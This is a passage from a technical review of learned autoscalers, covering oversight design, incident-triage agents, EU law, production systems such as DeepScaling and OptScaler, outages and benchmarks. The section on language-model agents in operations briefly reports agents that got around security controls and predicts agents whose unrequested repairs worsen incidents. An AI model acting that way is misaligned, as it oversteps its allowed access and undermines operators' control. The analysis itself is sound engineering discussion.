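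Much of the criticism of human oversight concerns people who approve or watch individual actions, but people can also supervise a controller before and after it acts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. The developers restricted the agents in advance, planned tasks with them, watched them work and reviewed the results. Supervision before and after the controller acts suits an autoscaler better than approving or watching each action, because engineers don't have to keep up with the controller.

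### Designs that are safe if nobody responds

If a controller needs approval for an action, its designer should decide what happens when nobody responds. If the action would remove many replicas, the safe default is to keep them running. Ten surplus replicas left running for eight hours overnight, until an engineer responds, waste 80 replica-hours but don't affect users.

It is harder to decide what to do when nobody answers a request for more capacity. Refusing the request may cause an outage, but granting it may waste money if the forecast is wrong. One compromise is to allow a limited increase that expires after a few hours unless someone renews it. AWS's automatic increase in maximum capacity is limited but does not expire.

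AWS's forecasts have a safe default in another respect. Predictive scaling sets a baseline capacity, a separate reactive rule sets capacity from current utilisation, and the group uses the higher of the two. If the forecast is too low, the reactive rule still protects the service. If it is too high, the operator pays for idle machines until someone notices. Engineers can then switch to forecast-only mode and reduce capacity by hand, as AWS's *Override forecast values using scheduled actions* recommends.

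The stop switch needs a safe default. If it cancels pending replicas that the policy requested during a surge, it can turn a minor fault into an outage. It is safer to keep all running and pending replicas at first and let the fallback controller slowly remove any surplus. The fallback controller should take over automatically in emergencies that develop too fast for people to handle, but engineers should decide when the policy may resume control.

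### Language-model agents in operations

Some teams now use language-model agents to investigate the alarms that reach their engineers. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates problems with Kiro, an Amazon coding tool that sends users' requests to many different language models. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The engineer on call read them and decided what to do.

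The agent mostly gathers information. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, and it has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts. It can also draft instructions for handling similar incidents, and engineers review these drafts. For ambiguous judgements, it consults models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence.

An agent that mostly reads can still cause an outage with a single bad change. In an investigation with 200 tool calls, the 3.1% that aren't reads would be about six calls. The agent's restricted access is better protection than its high share of reads. Somarouthu's team also makes the tool it describes, and a few successful cases don't show how often the agent's diagnoses are wrong.

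One of those cases shows how such an agent could help an autoscaler's operators. An alarm appeared to show that a whole model was short of capacity. The agent matched the errors to their routing records and found that 96.5% came from two of the isolated groups of servers, apparently because of uneven quotas. Adding replicas everywhere would probably have wasted money without fixing the quotas.

Boris Tane, who has founded a company based on the idea, argues that agents should go further and fix what they can, calling a person only for new kinds of problem. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects this to work in many cases, but worries about an incident in which the agents' repairs make things worse. People would join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done since. They might also have to counteract changes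 the agents were still making. The scenario is a prediction, based partly on OpenAI's account of agents that got around security controls in ways people hadn't expected.

An autoscaler that can only add or remove a few replicas can behave unexpectedly in far fewer ways than an agent can. But the two could easily interfere with each other. For example, an agent might detect high latency and order replicas that the autoscaler has already ordered. Only one controller should therefore set the replica count. The agent could request a higher minimum from that controller, subject to the same shield and rate limits as the policy, and page an engineer if its first attempt fails.

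### Whether EU law requires human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including the ability to monitor them, intervene and override their output. High-risk systems include safety components of critical digital infrastructure. An ordinary autoscaler probably falls outside this category, even if it runs in a large cloud data centre.

According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not qualify. The European Commission's draft guidelines classify an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not one that optimises a network or predicts its load. An autoscaler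 could qualify as a safety component if its provider sold it specifically to prevent physical harm, for example by keeping an emergency alarm service running.

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament. The duties for AI safety components built into products that other EU safety laws cover apply from 2 August 2028. A new provision in Article 6 that narrows the category also takes effect then, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. In the eight months between the two dates, whether an autoscaler is excluded would therefore depend mainly on the definition of a safety component and the Commission's guidelines.

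## Production deployments and reported failures

Few companies have reported using reinforcement learning to scale live services, but the payments company Ant Group has. *DeepScaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes the autoscaler that the company uses for 135 of its payment services. The autoscaler had been running for over six months according to the paper's introduction, and for more than a year according to the deployment section.

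### How DeepScaling chooses a replica count

Ant Group runs more than 3,000 services in over a million containers, and it requires more than 99.9995% of requests to succeed in every second. That leaves almost no room for trial and error on live traffic, so DeepScaling tries its actions on a model of the service first. It works in three stages:

1. A forecaster predicts seven kinds of work for each service, including incoming requests, database accesses and file operations. It uses a graph neural network, which learns from the links between items. Here the links show which services call which, so a rise in logins can raise the forecast for the services behind the login page.
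2. An estimator takes the forecast and a proposed number of replicas, and predicts processor utilisation. It also receives the time of day, which lets it learn about scheduled jobs that use the processor without any user traffic.
3. A Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term value of each action, proposes adding replicas, removing some or changing nothing. The estimator predicts the resulting utilisation, and the two repeat this until the prediction is within five percentage points of the target. Only then does DeepScaling change the real number of replicas.

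Suppose the target utilisation is 65% and the estimator predicts 85% for 100 replicas in the next half hour. If the Q-network adds ten replicas at a time and utilisation falls in proportion, the estimator predicts 77% for 110 replicas, 71% for 120 and 65% for 130. DeepScaling then orders all 30 replicas at once.

Reinforcement learning plays a smaller role here than the name suggests. If predicted utilisation always falls as replicas are added, an engineer could find the right number by binary search, which takes at most 11 tries for a service with up to 1,800 replicas. The Q-network mainly speeds up the search. A bad proposal from it does little harm because the search continues until the estimator's prediction is close to the target, but a bad forecast or estimate directly affects the live service.

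Over a month of past records from 58 services, the estimator's largest error was 2.69 percentage points, compared with about 21 for three simpler methods. But those records cover the replica counts that earlier controllers and administrators chose, so they are weaker evidence of its accuracy at the smaller counts DeepScaling is meant to find.

Forecasting matters because replicas take time to start. Ant Group can start a replica it has kept warm within 15 seconds, but a cold start takes up to five minutes. When Wang and colleagues removed the forecaster, utilisation on two test services varied much more, because cold replicas were often ready only after the load had changed again.

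### Raising the target until something breaks

DeepScaling also sets the utilisation target automatically. It starts from the highest utilisation the service has reached in normal operation and raises the target by five percentage points at a time, once a day in the tests. When its monitor detects an SLO violation, such as abnormally slow responses, it lowers the target by five points and stops raising it. The target for one test service rose from 50% to 65%. Above 71% utilisation, many of that service's requests timed out.

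This is exploration on the service itself, although in small daily steps that are easy to reverse. The final target leaves little room for error. If utilisation rises in proportion to load, a service at 65% reaches 71% when load is 9% above the forecast. DeepScaling accepts utilisation within five points of the target, and a service at 70% reaches 71% when load is only 1.4% above the forecast. Warm replicas can make up the shortfall in 15 seconds, but a service that depends on cold starts could be overloaded for five minutes.

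The published algorithm never raises the target again after the first violation. If a failing database causes three violations in a row, the target drops from 65% to 50%, and the service needs 30% more replicas until someone resets the target. This wastes capacity but is much safer than running too few replicas.

Wang and colleagues report that DeepScaling saves an average of more than 30,000 processor cores a day compared with the company's previous rules, or about 220 cores per service (55 of the company's standard four-core replicas). They don't report how many SLO violations, rollbacks or incidents occurred in production, and they compared DeepScaling with other research autoscalers only in simulation. The deployment is therefore good evidence that such a controller can save capacity for a long time on demanding services, but much weaker evidence about how often it fails.

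### What OptScaler does differently

Zou and colleagues later described another Ant Group autoscaler, OptScaler, which manages more than 100 applications at Alipay, the company's payment platform. It also forecasts load and estimates processor utilisation, but it doesn't use reinforcement learning. It chooses the number of machines by solving an optimisation problem with explicit limits on that number, how fast it can change, and how busy the machines may get.

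OptScaler plans ahead because it can't add machines quickly. In the simulations, it could start four machines at a time and each took five minutes, so it could add at most 24 in half an hour. If a peak at 9:00 needs 60 more machines, it has to begin by 7:30. OptScaler uses a method called model predictive control, in which it plans 11 half-hour intervals ahead, carries out only the first step, and makes a new plan half an hour later.

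For a single application, the estimator is

c = b + w·(y ÷ x) + ε

Here c is utilisation, b is the machine's background load, y is the number of requests per second, x is the number of machines, and w is the work that each request causes. The random error ε has a standard deviation of σ_b + σ_w·(y ÷ x), so predictions are less certain on busier machines. To keep utilisation below a ceiling c* with 95% probability, OptScaler needs

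x ≥ (w + 1.645·σ_w)·y ÷ (c* − b − 1.645·σ_b)

Suppose the forecast is 20,000 requests a second, the ceiling is 50% and the background load is 5%. Each request per second adds 0.2 percentage points to a machine's utilisation, σ_w is 0.02 and σ_b is 1. The formula gives 108 machines. Without the allowance for uncertainty it would give 89, so the safety margin is 19 machines. An operator can see and question that margin much more easily than one hidden in a neural network's weights.

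OptScaler also corrects w whenever new readings arrive, whereas DeepScaling usually updates its models every two weeks. If a software release makes each request use more processor time, the error appears in OptScaler's next reading and w rises. In simulations on three groups of applications, a similar autoscaler that never corrected its estimator exceeded the 50% CPU ceiling in 13.6%, 2.7% and 6.5% of minutes, compared with 0.7%, 0.6% and 0.7% for OptScaler. Some of that improvement came from using 5% to 29% more machines. Zou and colleagues count every minute above the ceiling as an SLO violation, although users would probably not notice a processor at 51%.

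Before deployment, OptScaler's developers tested it on one live cluster for most of a day. Utilisation stayed between 40% and 48% during the daytime, and the cluster used 152.9 machines on average instead of a fixed allocation of 190. They did not run the competing autoscalers live because their violation rates exceeded 2% in simulation. This protected customers, but it means the only live comparison is with the fixed allocation.

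Zou and colleagues don't compare OptScaler with DeepScaling, so the change of method isn't evidence that reinforcement learning failed at Ant Group. They argue that engineers will trust OptScaler more than a black-box method because they can trace an unexpected decision to a particular limit or parameter.

### Why Autopilot is hard to classify

Google's Autopilot is a much larger deployment. In 2020, the jobs it managed accounted for over 48% of the company's total resource use, according to Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues. Autopilot changes both the number of replicas and their processor and memory limits. There is disagreement about whether the way it sets those limits counts as reinforcement learning.

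One of its methods is a simple rule that summarises a job's past use, giving recent readings more weight. A processor reading loses half its weight every 12 hours and a memory reading every 48 hours. For some jobs, the method then takes a percentile weighted by load. Suppose a job uses one core 95% of the time and ten cores the other 5%. The ordinary 90th percentile is one core, and a limit of one core would slow the job down whenever it was busy. Weighted by load, the busy periods make up 34% of the total, so the 90th percentile is ten cores.

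The other method runs many versions of such a rule, each with its own decay rate for old data and its own safety margin. It scores each version on the limits it would have set in the past. Use above the limit, idle capacity below it and frequent changes all raise the score. Autopilot then applies the version with the lowest score, after adding a penalty for switching between versions.

Rzadca and colleagues say that Autopilot borrows ideas from reinforcement learning, whereas Khilji and colleagues class it as an "ML-augmented heuristic". The second description is closer to how it works, because Autopilot can use logs to score a memory limit without trying it. For example, a job that used six gigabytes under a limit of ten would have used about six under a limit of eight, so the same logs can score both limits. This avoids most of the exploration that makes reinforcement learning risky. The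 method works less well when the old limit affected how much memory the job used, for example because the operating system killed the job when it ran out of memory.

Google lets Autopilot take some risks on live jobs. Borg, the system that runs Google's jobs, has a published maximum expected rate of interruptions for updates or more urgent work. When actual interruptions are below that rate, Autopilot can use some of the difference to try tighter limits, which will occasionally make a task run out of memory. Teams already design their jobs to survive interruptions at the published rate, so these experiments add no new kind of failure. Autopilot still cut by a factor of ten the number of jobs severely affected by memory failures. An operator could set a similar allowance for a learned autoscaler, but only for services that tolerate losing replicas.

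### Is reinforcement learning used in production?

Khilji and colleagues state that reinforcement learning for service orchestration, which includes scaling, placement and routing, "is not used in production at scale". Asadi, Ali and colleagues call its adoption in production negligible in *Challenges in Designing Robust RL-Based Autoscalers* (2025). The organisers of the PACMI workshop write in *Practical Adoption Challenges of ML for Systems* (2025) that deployments of machine learning in computer systems in general "remain rare". They attribute many of the difficulties to matters outside the learning itself, such as reliability, debugging and fitting models into a company's release process.

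DeepScaling is a partial exception. It has a real reinforcement-learning component and has managed 135 important services for months, but these are less than 5% of the company's services, and the component only searches a model. Khilji and colleagues' statement fits the published evidence if "at scale" means that reinforcement learning has replaced ordinary autoscalers across a large company. However, reinforcement learning has been used on live services.

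The small number of deployments also limits what anyone can learn from incident reports. Neither Ant Group paper describes an outage that its autoscaler caused. The most serious harm with published figures is the 56-fold increase in SLO violations under untrained controllers in AWARE's tests, which ran on a test cluster.

A lack of reported failures is weak evidence of safety. Companies choose which incidents to publish, and an incident report may list "insufficient capacity" as the cause without identifying the controller that set it. A fallback controller can also hide a bad policy by correcting its mistakes before users notice. Even if DeepScaling had run 135 services for a full year without an outage, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one outage per 45 service-years. This estimate also assumes that the services fail independently, which may not be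 true because they share the same models.

### Three ways a trained policy fails

Because there are no incident reports, evidence about failures comes mainly from experiments. Asadi and colleagues tested two autoscalers trained with PPO on real and synthetic workloads. They trace unstable policies and poor performance to changes in the workload or system, interference from other controllers, and late or unreliable measurements.

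Workload changes can make a policy's past experience misleading. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines* describes several kinds of controller that were trained on one variable workload and then run on five different ones. Some adapted and others collapsed. A software change can have the same effect. Suppose a policy has learned that ten replicas are right for 700 requests a second, and a new release reduces each replica's capacity from 100 requests a second to 70. The ten replicas now run at 100% utilisation. The HPA would respond to the higher utilisation by scaling up to 15, but a policy that relies mainly on the request rate may do nothing, because that rate hasn't changed. A watchdog that compares predicted with measured utilisation would detect the difference between 70% and 100%, and could hand control to the HPA.

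Interference from other processes makes it hard for a policy to learn the effects of its own actions. If the policy adds three replicas just as maintenance removes three others, capacity doesn't change, and the learning algorithm records that adding replicas has no effect. The survey *Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud-Native and Federated Cloud-Edge Computing Environments* (2026) warns that badly coordinated autoscalers can issue conflicting commands or destabilize each other.

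Ordinary rules have this problem too. Suppose the example service has ten replicas, each requesting one core and using 70% of it, and its software can't use more than one core. A vertical autoscaler then doubles each request to two cores. The replicas do the same work, so measured utilisation falls to 35%, and the HPA formula gives ⌈10 × 35 ÷ 70⌉ = 5. Those five replicas are overloaded, but each can use only half of what it requests, so measured utilisation is 50%. The formula therefore reduces the count to four replicas, then to three, and it stays there. The service can then answer only 300 of its 700 requests a second. A shield that set a minimum of seven replicas from the request rate would have prevented this. The survey recommends a component that resolves conflicts between horizontal, vertical and custom autoscalers.

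Late and unreliable measurements make both problems harder to detect. Asadi and colleagues conclude that autoscaling is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the controller has incomplete evidence about the system's state. They argue that better learning algorithms won't be enough, and that designers have to model the missing information and the changing system. For interference, it is often simpler to use the rule suggested earlier for operations agents, where only one controller sets the replica count and receives a record of every change the others make.

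### Slack's outage of 4 January 2021

Outages under ordinary, rule-based autoscalers show how these mechanisms work in production. One of the best documented happened at Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the first working day of 2021. According to Slack's *Monday January 4, 2021* (2021), errors began around 6:00 a.m. Pacific time, and by about 7:00 nobody could use the service. Engineers repaired the system that sets up new servers at around 8:13, and most customers were back by 9:15, though errors remained elevated until 10:40.

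In *Slack's Outage on January 4th 2021*, Slack traces the outage to an overloaded part of its cloud provider's network, which had not grown fast enough as people returned from the holidays. Slack's autoscaler added and removed web servers based on processor utilisation and the share of worker threads in use, where each thread handles one request at a time. As the network slowed, threads spent more time waiting for replies from other systems. Waiting uses almost no processor time, so utilisation fell and the autoscaler removed servers during the outage.

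The measurements were accurate, but low processor use no longer meant low demand. On the example service, a network fault that halved the work each replica completed would reduce utilisation from 70% to 35%, and the HPA would recommend cutting ten replicas to five. If the fault outlasted the stabilisation window, the window would only delay that cut, as with the overloaded gateway described earlier. A minimum replica count based on incoming requests would prevent the cut, as would a rule against removing capacity while errors or response times are high.

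Busy threads then accumulated, and the autoscaler tried to add 1,200 servers between 7:01 and 7:15. The service that prepares new servers depended on the same slow network and hit both a limit on open files and a quota at the cloud provider, so many of the new servers never became usable. They still counted towards the group's maximum size, which left no room for working replacements.

Limiting how many servers could start at once would have protected the preparation service, but it would also have slowed recovery if everything else had been working. Operators could test how many servers the service can prepare at once and set the limit just below that number. The controller should also remove servers that fail to start so that they don't count toward the maximum.

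Engineers had trouble intervening because their monitoring dashboards failed early in the outage. Some logged in to individual servers to investigate but lost their connections when the autoscaler removed those servers. A watchdog that relied on the same network would have had similar difficulty. Its measurements need a separate route, and if they stop arriving, the safe response is to keep existing capacity.

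Another Slack outage, on 12 May 2020, shows that harm from scaling can be delayed. The outage began at 4:45 p.m., but Slack's account begins at about 8:30 that morning, when a database came under heavy load. Slack added many web servers that day, but a fault in the program that updated its load balancers, which distribute requests, kept the new servers off their lists. Nothing seemed wrong until traffic fell in the afternoon and the autoscaler removed older servers, which were the ones still on those lists.

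A learned autoscaler almost certainly would not have connected the outage with the morning's decisions. At 15-second intervals, the eight and a quarter hours between them contain 1,980 decisions, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces a penalty that far ahead to about two billionths of its weight. The autoscaler would more probably have learned that removing servers in the afternoon is dangerous. The useful safeguard here is to check directly that each new server is receiving requests and raise an alarm if it isn't.

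### Overloads that outlast their cause

Sometimes a service stays overloaded after the original fault has gone. Bronson and colleagues named this a metastable failure in 2021. A year later, Huang and colleagues examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and found that such failures had caused at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade.

Repeated requests are a common cause. Suppose the example service has ten replicas that can together answer 1,000 requests a second, and it receives 700. Users' software gives up after two seconds and retries once. A network fault then stops all replies for 30 seconds. When it ends, at least 21,000 requests are waiting, which would take 21 seconds to clear. New requests join the back of the queue, so they also time out and are sent again. The service now receives 1,400 requests a second, so the queue keeps growing although the network is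 healthy and real demand never rose. The replicas are fully busy, but most of their answers come after the users' software has given up.

Adding two replicas makes no visible difference, because it raises capacity to only 1,200 requests and the load is 1,400. The service needs more than 14 replicas to shrink the queue, twice as many as it would need for the original 700 requests. A policy that explores in small steps during such an overload could therefore learn that extra replicas don't help. If the bottleneck is a shared database, adding replicas can even make the overload worse.

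The most effective safeguards are in the service itself. If it limits retries to 10% of the original traffic, load rises only to 770 requests a second and the ten replicas recover by themselves. The service can also discard requests whose senders have given up, or reject some new ones until the queue clears. A watchdog can detect the condition when processors are busy but few replies succeed, and pause the policy's learning until the condition ends.

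Metastable failures are also a reason for caution about autoscalers that keep raising utilisation. If each failed request causes one retry, an overload can continue after the original fault ends whenever normal load is above half of capacity. DeepScaling raises its utilisation target until responses slow down, which finds the point where a service starts to fail under normal conditions. A service at 65% utilisation can be well below that point and still be unable to recover from a 30-second fault. To find a target that allows recovery, engineers have to cause a short fault in a test environment, end it, and check whether the queue clears without help.

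## Whether learned controllers outperform well-tuned rules

A learned autoscaler can harm users in ways that a fixed rule cannot, for example by exploring on live traffic. An operator should accept that risk only if the controller outperforms a well-tuned rule by enough to make up for it. Suppose a learned controller saves two replicas that cost 5 cents an hour each, or $876 a year. If it also causes one extra $10,000 outage every ten years, the operator loses money on average. Ant Group, where DeepScaling saves more than 30,000 processor cores, has far more to gain, but its outages also cost more.

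Much of the published evidence can't settle whether learned controllers outperform well-tuned rules, because researchers often compare the controllers with weak rules. Two studies from 2026 used stronger rules.

### Three influential systems, tested again

Khilji and colleagues re-ran three widely cited learned controllers. DeepRM selects which jobs to run on a cluster with limited resources. Decima schedules data-processing jobs whose stages depend on one another. The third, a 2019 autoscaler by Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, changes the number and size of a service's containers.

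Before the tests, Khilji and colleagues wrote down nine predictions that each of three learned controllers would do worse than a conventional rule included in its released software under each of three disturbances. The disturbances were late measurements, a workload in which a few jobs or requests take very long, and small deliberate errors in the learned controller's measurements. Seven of the predictions were wrong. The other two concerned the Rossi autoscaler, which had already done worse than its rule without any disturbance.

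Khilji and colleagues don't conclude from this that learned controllers cope well with disturbances, although it seems to show that. One reason is the result they got when they replaced the Rossi autoscaler's threshold rule with a copy of the HPA. The table shows which controller had the lower cost over the same 30 stretches of traffic, and by how many units. The cost score gives a weight of 90% to SLO violations, 9% to resource use and 1% to scaling changes.

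| Condition | Learned autoscaler against its bundled rule | Learned autoscaler against the HPA copy |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | Rule ahead by 86 | HPA ahead by 32 |
| Measurements 10 seconds late | Learned ahead by 965 | Learned ahead by 23 |
| A few very long requests | Rule ahead by 106 | HPA ahead by 52 |
| Errors in the learned controller's measurements | Rule ahead by 91 | HPA ahead by 37 |

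The lead of 965 units comes mostly from the bundled rule's failure. Like the faulty rule in the earlier example, it reacted to readings that did not yet reflect its own changes. It swung between the smallest and largest permitted number of replicas, repeatedly leaving the service overloaded by a factor of about three. The rule remained competitive when delays were two seconds or less.

The HPA copy did not oscillate in this way. Khilji and colleagues credit its tolerance band and stabilisation window, but the window can't be the whole explanation, because with a 50% target and no window the HPA beat the learned autoscaler even when measurements were late. Its 15-second interval probably helped, because a ten-second-old reading reflects the previous decision if new replicas start at once.

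The learned autoscaler's remaining lead also depends on how the HPA is tuned. Khilji and colleagues tried four utilisation targets, each with and without the window. When measurements arrived late, the learned autoscaler's largest lead was 62 units, over an HPA with a cautious 40% target and the full window. At targets of 60% and 70%, the HPA outperformed the learned autoscaler.

### Other reasons for doubt

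The Rossi autoscaler keeps learning while it runs. When Khilji and colleagues froze its policy, its cost without disturbances rose from 204 to 609. When measurements arrived late, the learning version beat the bundled rule by 965 units, but the frozen version lost to it by 234. An operator who stops learning to protect users from exploration could lose the advantage that justified using the controller.

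The cost score also obscures how often the learned autoscaler makes scaling changes. Without any disturbance, it made about 1,500 per stretch of traffic, compared with 56 for the bundled rule. When Khilji and colleagues recalculated the score with a weight of 0.30 on changes instead of 0.01, the bundled rule's lead grew from 99 to 487 units. On a live service, some of those changes could mean restarting containers.

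The two schedulers did well for other reasons. When measurements were late, the test made the rule compared with DeepRM do nothing in 69% of steps, because the rule had chosen a job it could no longer start. When Khilji and colleagues had the rule start the first job that fitted instead, DeepRM's lead shrank by about 63%.

Decima's published 21% advantage came from a live cluster of 25 machines. The released software contains only a simulator and omits the strongest competing scheduler, so nobody can use it to check that figure. Khilji and colleagues retrained Decima and found a 3% advantage over the best conventional rule in the released evaluation. Decima also outperformed that rule at most of the tested delays, but the rule won 24 of 30 runs at one of them, so a study that tested only one delay could have favored either.

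All three tests ran in simulators that leave out competition for shared hardware and other common causes of slow responses, so the results don't show how any of these controllers would perform in production. Still, the tests show that a learned controller's gain over a convenient rule can mostly disappear when the controller is compared with a rule that operators use.

### Six learning algorithms against the HPA

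*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines* uses the RLScale-Bench benchmark to compare six reinforcement learning algorithms with the HPA in a simulated Kubernetes service. The researchers trained each algorithm with five random seeds, for 50,000 steps per run, on traffic that rose and fell at random. They then ran every policy on six traffic patterns for a simulated hour, or 240 decisions.

The HPA, with a utilisation target of 70%, was cheaper than every usable learned controller on all six traffic patterns. It had no violations on constant, periodic or steadily rising traffic. The table shows results for the HPA and the four learning algorithms that worked, on the two patterns with abrupt changes.

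| Controller | Cost on bursty traffic, relative to the HPA | Violation score, bursty traffic | Violation score, one sudden spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPA | – | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| DQN | 16% higher | 17.4 | 32.5 |
| PPO | 24% higher | 13.7 | 19.1 |
| SAC | 48% higher | 8.1 | 18.9 |
| A2C | 52% higher | 12.4 | 23.3 |

On bursty traffic, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the HPA at 24% higher cost. On sudden spikes, the HPA scored 15.0 and the best learned controller 18.9 (lower is better), although the learned scores varied so much between seeds that the difference may be chance. This contradicts the paper's summary, according to which the best learned controllers also beat the HPA on spikes.

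PPO's lower number of violations on bursty traffic more likely came from the extra spare replicas it kept running than from learned anticipation, which is the paper's explanation. Anticipation is doubtful because the benchmark generates bursts at random times and the policy receives only current measurements. An operator could get spare replicas from the HPA by lowering its target to about 56%, which would also cost roughly 24% more. The study tested the HPA only at a 70% target, so it can't show whether PPO would beat an HPA with the same budget.

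The study calls its HPA "calibrated" because its 70% target is a realistic production setting, but the target was not tuned for each pattern. The HPA also lacks a stabilisation window. The paper describes no start-up delay, so the results are most relevant to services whose replicas start almost immediately.

#### Numbers that don't fit

The paper defines its violation scores as the number of decision steps in which latency or errors exceeded their limits, but the reported scores can't be such counts. Each test had 240 steps, so no score could exceed 240, yet the DDPG algorithm scored 988.6 on steadily rising traffic. The HPA scored 10.8 on variable traffic in each of its five runs, but a count of steps must be a whole number.

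The reported costs also conflict with the stated price. At one cent per replica per step, running one replica for the whole test costs $2.40, but the reported cost is $0.0011. The relative costs are more credible because they match the reported replica counts. The 54% reduction in violations is valid if the paper measured every controller in the same unit, but an operator can't convert it into minutes of slow service.

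#### Why DDPG collapsed to one replica

DDPG ended up running a single replica in all five training runs. It was the cheapest controller to run on every traffic pattern, but had by far the most violations on all except constant traffic. The reward did not encourage this behaviour, because it penalised a violation as heavily as running 100 replicas for one step, so running two fewer replicas could not offset a violation.

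The paper blames a mismatch between DDPG's output and the available actions. DDPG produces a number between −1 and 1, but a service can only add or remove whole replicas. The benchmark therefore divides the range into five parts:

| Output | Action |
|---|---|
| Below −0.6 | Remove two replicas |
| −0.6 to −0.2 | Remove one |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | No change |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Add one |
| Above 0.6 | Add two |

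Outputs of 0.25 and 0.55 both add one replica and earn the same reward, so training has no signal for choosing between them. Raising the output from 0.59 to 0.61 adds a second replica and can change the reward abruptly. If the output settles below −0.2, the controller keeps removing replicas until one is left.

TD3, a related algorithm, seems to have failed by using too few replicas in some runs and too many in others. On every pattern, its average violation score is 60% of DDPG's, and its average cost is what three runs at one replica and two at the maximum of ten would produce. The average of about five replicas would look reasonable to anyone who hadn't seen the individual runs.

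The mismatch can't be the only cause, because SAC's output is also continuous and SAC worked. The paper suggests that SAC benefited from exploring more, and that longer training might have helped the others. FIRM and AWARE also use DDPG, but mainly to set processor and memory limits, which can take almost any value. For replica counts, it is safer to use an algorithm that selects whole numbers and to enforce a minimum that rises with load.

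### Why operators don't adopt research autoscalers

Better test scores alone would not be enough for most operators. Straesser and colleagues give six reasons why research autoscalers rarely reach production:

- Most either forecast load or react to it, although real services need both.
- Many rely on processor or memory readings that don't suit every service.
- They have too many settings, which engineers may need to change after each software update.
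- They assume that measurements are complete and on time.
- They ignore other automatic systems, such as load balancers and health checks.
- They don't explain their decisions.

Straesser and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can reduce the number of settings but introduces the reward design and retraining problems described earlier.

Their own experiments show how much a simple rule can gain without learning. On three hours of production traffic, they applied the HPA formula to the time the monitoring system took to collect readings from each replica, which rises sharply when a replica is overloaded. Scaling on this delay reduced SLO violations by 9% compared with scaling on processor use, at almost the same cost. Scaling on measurements of waiting work inside the application reduced violations by 13% but cost 37% more.

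In the experiments, health checks also restarted overloaded replicas up to 486 times in a 24-hour run. An autoscaler that doesn't account for these restarts will overestimate the service's capacity. A simple simulator would miss them, so a policy trained in one will not have learned to respond to them.

### Results that change with the test

Results from one research group don't always hold up in another group's tests. In *ScalerEval*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PBScaler, an autoscaler their own group had developed. It uses machine learning to predict SLO violations and then searches for a better allocation, without reinforcement learning. On a demonstration online shop, PBScaler and an HPA with a 50% target each missed the 500-millisecond target for about 3% of requests, but PBScaler used 7% less processor time.

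In *ScaleBench*, Wang, Alam and Ullah (2026) ran PBScaler on the same shop with the same latency target and similar traffic. PBScaler missed the latency target for 29.5% of requests, even though they had retrained its predictor for their cluster. The HPA missed it for 1% of requests with a 50% utilization target and 4.71% with an 80% utilization target. PBScaler ran many replicas but latency still spiked often, so it was apparently adding replicas to the wrong services.

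The second cluster had eight processor cores in total instead of 32, and PBScaler itself ran on it, so the controller may have competed with the shop for processor time. Both studies used only a short stretch of traffic, so neither gives a reliable estimate of PBScaler's usual performance. But a controller that works on one cluster and fails on another is risky for an operator whose cluster resembles neither.

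Moving a policy to a new application is an even harder test. In *Can Reinforcement Learning be Generalized for Efficient Auto-Scaling in Containerized Clouds?*, Santos, Reppas and colleagues trained policies on a database with two services and ran them without retraining on a shop with 11. Their neural network accepts any number of services in any order. The policies could control the shop, but the one trained to reduce latency used more replicas than the one trained to reduce cost (an average of 47 versus 36) and was slightly slower (1,045 versus 1,030 milliseconds).

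Santos and colleagues call this performance acceptable, but latency stayed near one second under every policy, so the extra replicas apparently didn't help users. The study didn't include the HPA, which needs no retraining for a new application.

RLScale-Bench is a milder test because it changes only the traffic. PPO had no violations on constant, periodic or steadily rising traffic, although it had not trained on any of them. It did worse on bursts and sudden spikes. DDPG failed on both new traffic and the traffic it was trained on, so its failure is evidence of poor training rather than difficulty with new conditions.

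### Where learning has the best case

The strongest results for learned controllers are in scheduling. In Khilji and colleagues' test without disturbances, jobs had an average slowdown of 36.5 under DeepRM, compared with 61.0 under a conventional packing rule. Slowdown is a job's completion time, including waiting, divided by the time it would take if it started at once. A scheduler has to decide which jobs get which resources, and a single threshold can't express that choice.

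Decima also beat a second scheduler, which favours the job with the least work left, in all four conditions. Khilji and colleagues describe this scheduler as stronger than the rule in the released software, but it did worse. With errors in its measurements, Decima beat the second scheduler by about 150,000 units of job completion time and the original rule by only about 2,000. Beating the second scheduler is therefore weaker evidence for Decima than it first appears.

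Learned controllers could have an advantage in applications with many connected services. Separate HPAs ignore the connections between services, so they can shrink the services behind an overloaded gateway. A learned controller could take the whole application into account, but it would have far more combinations of actions to learn about. With ten services and five possible scaling actions for each, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations at every step.

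*Autothrottle* (2022) splits control between a learning component and simple local controllers. The learning component monitors the whole application's SLO and sets a throttling target for each service, which is how often the operating system should hold back a container that has used up its processor allowance. The local controllers adjust each service's allowance to meet its target. They can respond quickly, while the learning component makes fewer decisions.

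Learning could also help when bursts have warning signs, unlike the random bursts in RLScale-Bench. However, a load forecast may work just as well without requiring exploration.

The case for learned controllers is weakest for a single service with steady or slowly changing load. Khilji and colleagues argue that the most credible results for reinforcement learning are in simple scaling and load balancing, where ordinary rules already work well. The gain there rarely justifies operating a learned component.

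### What a fair test would include

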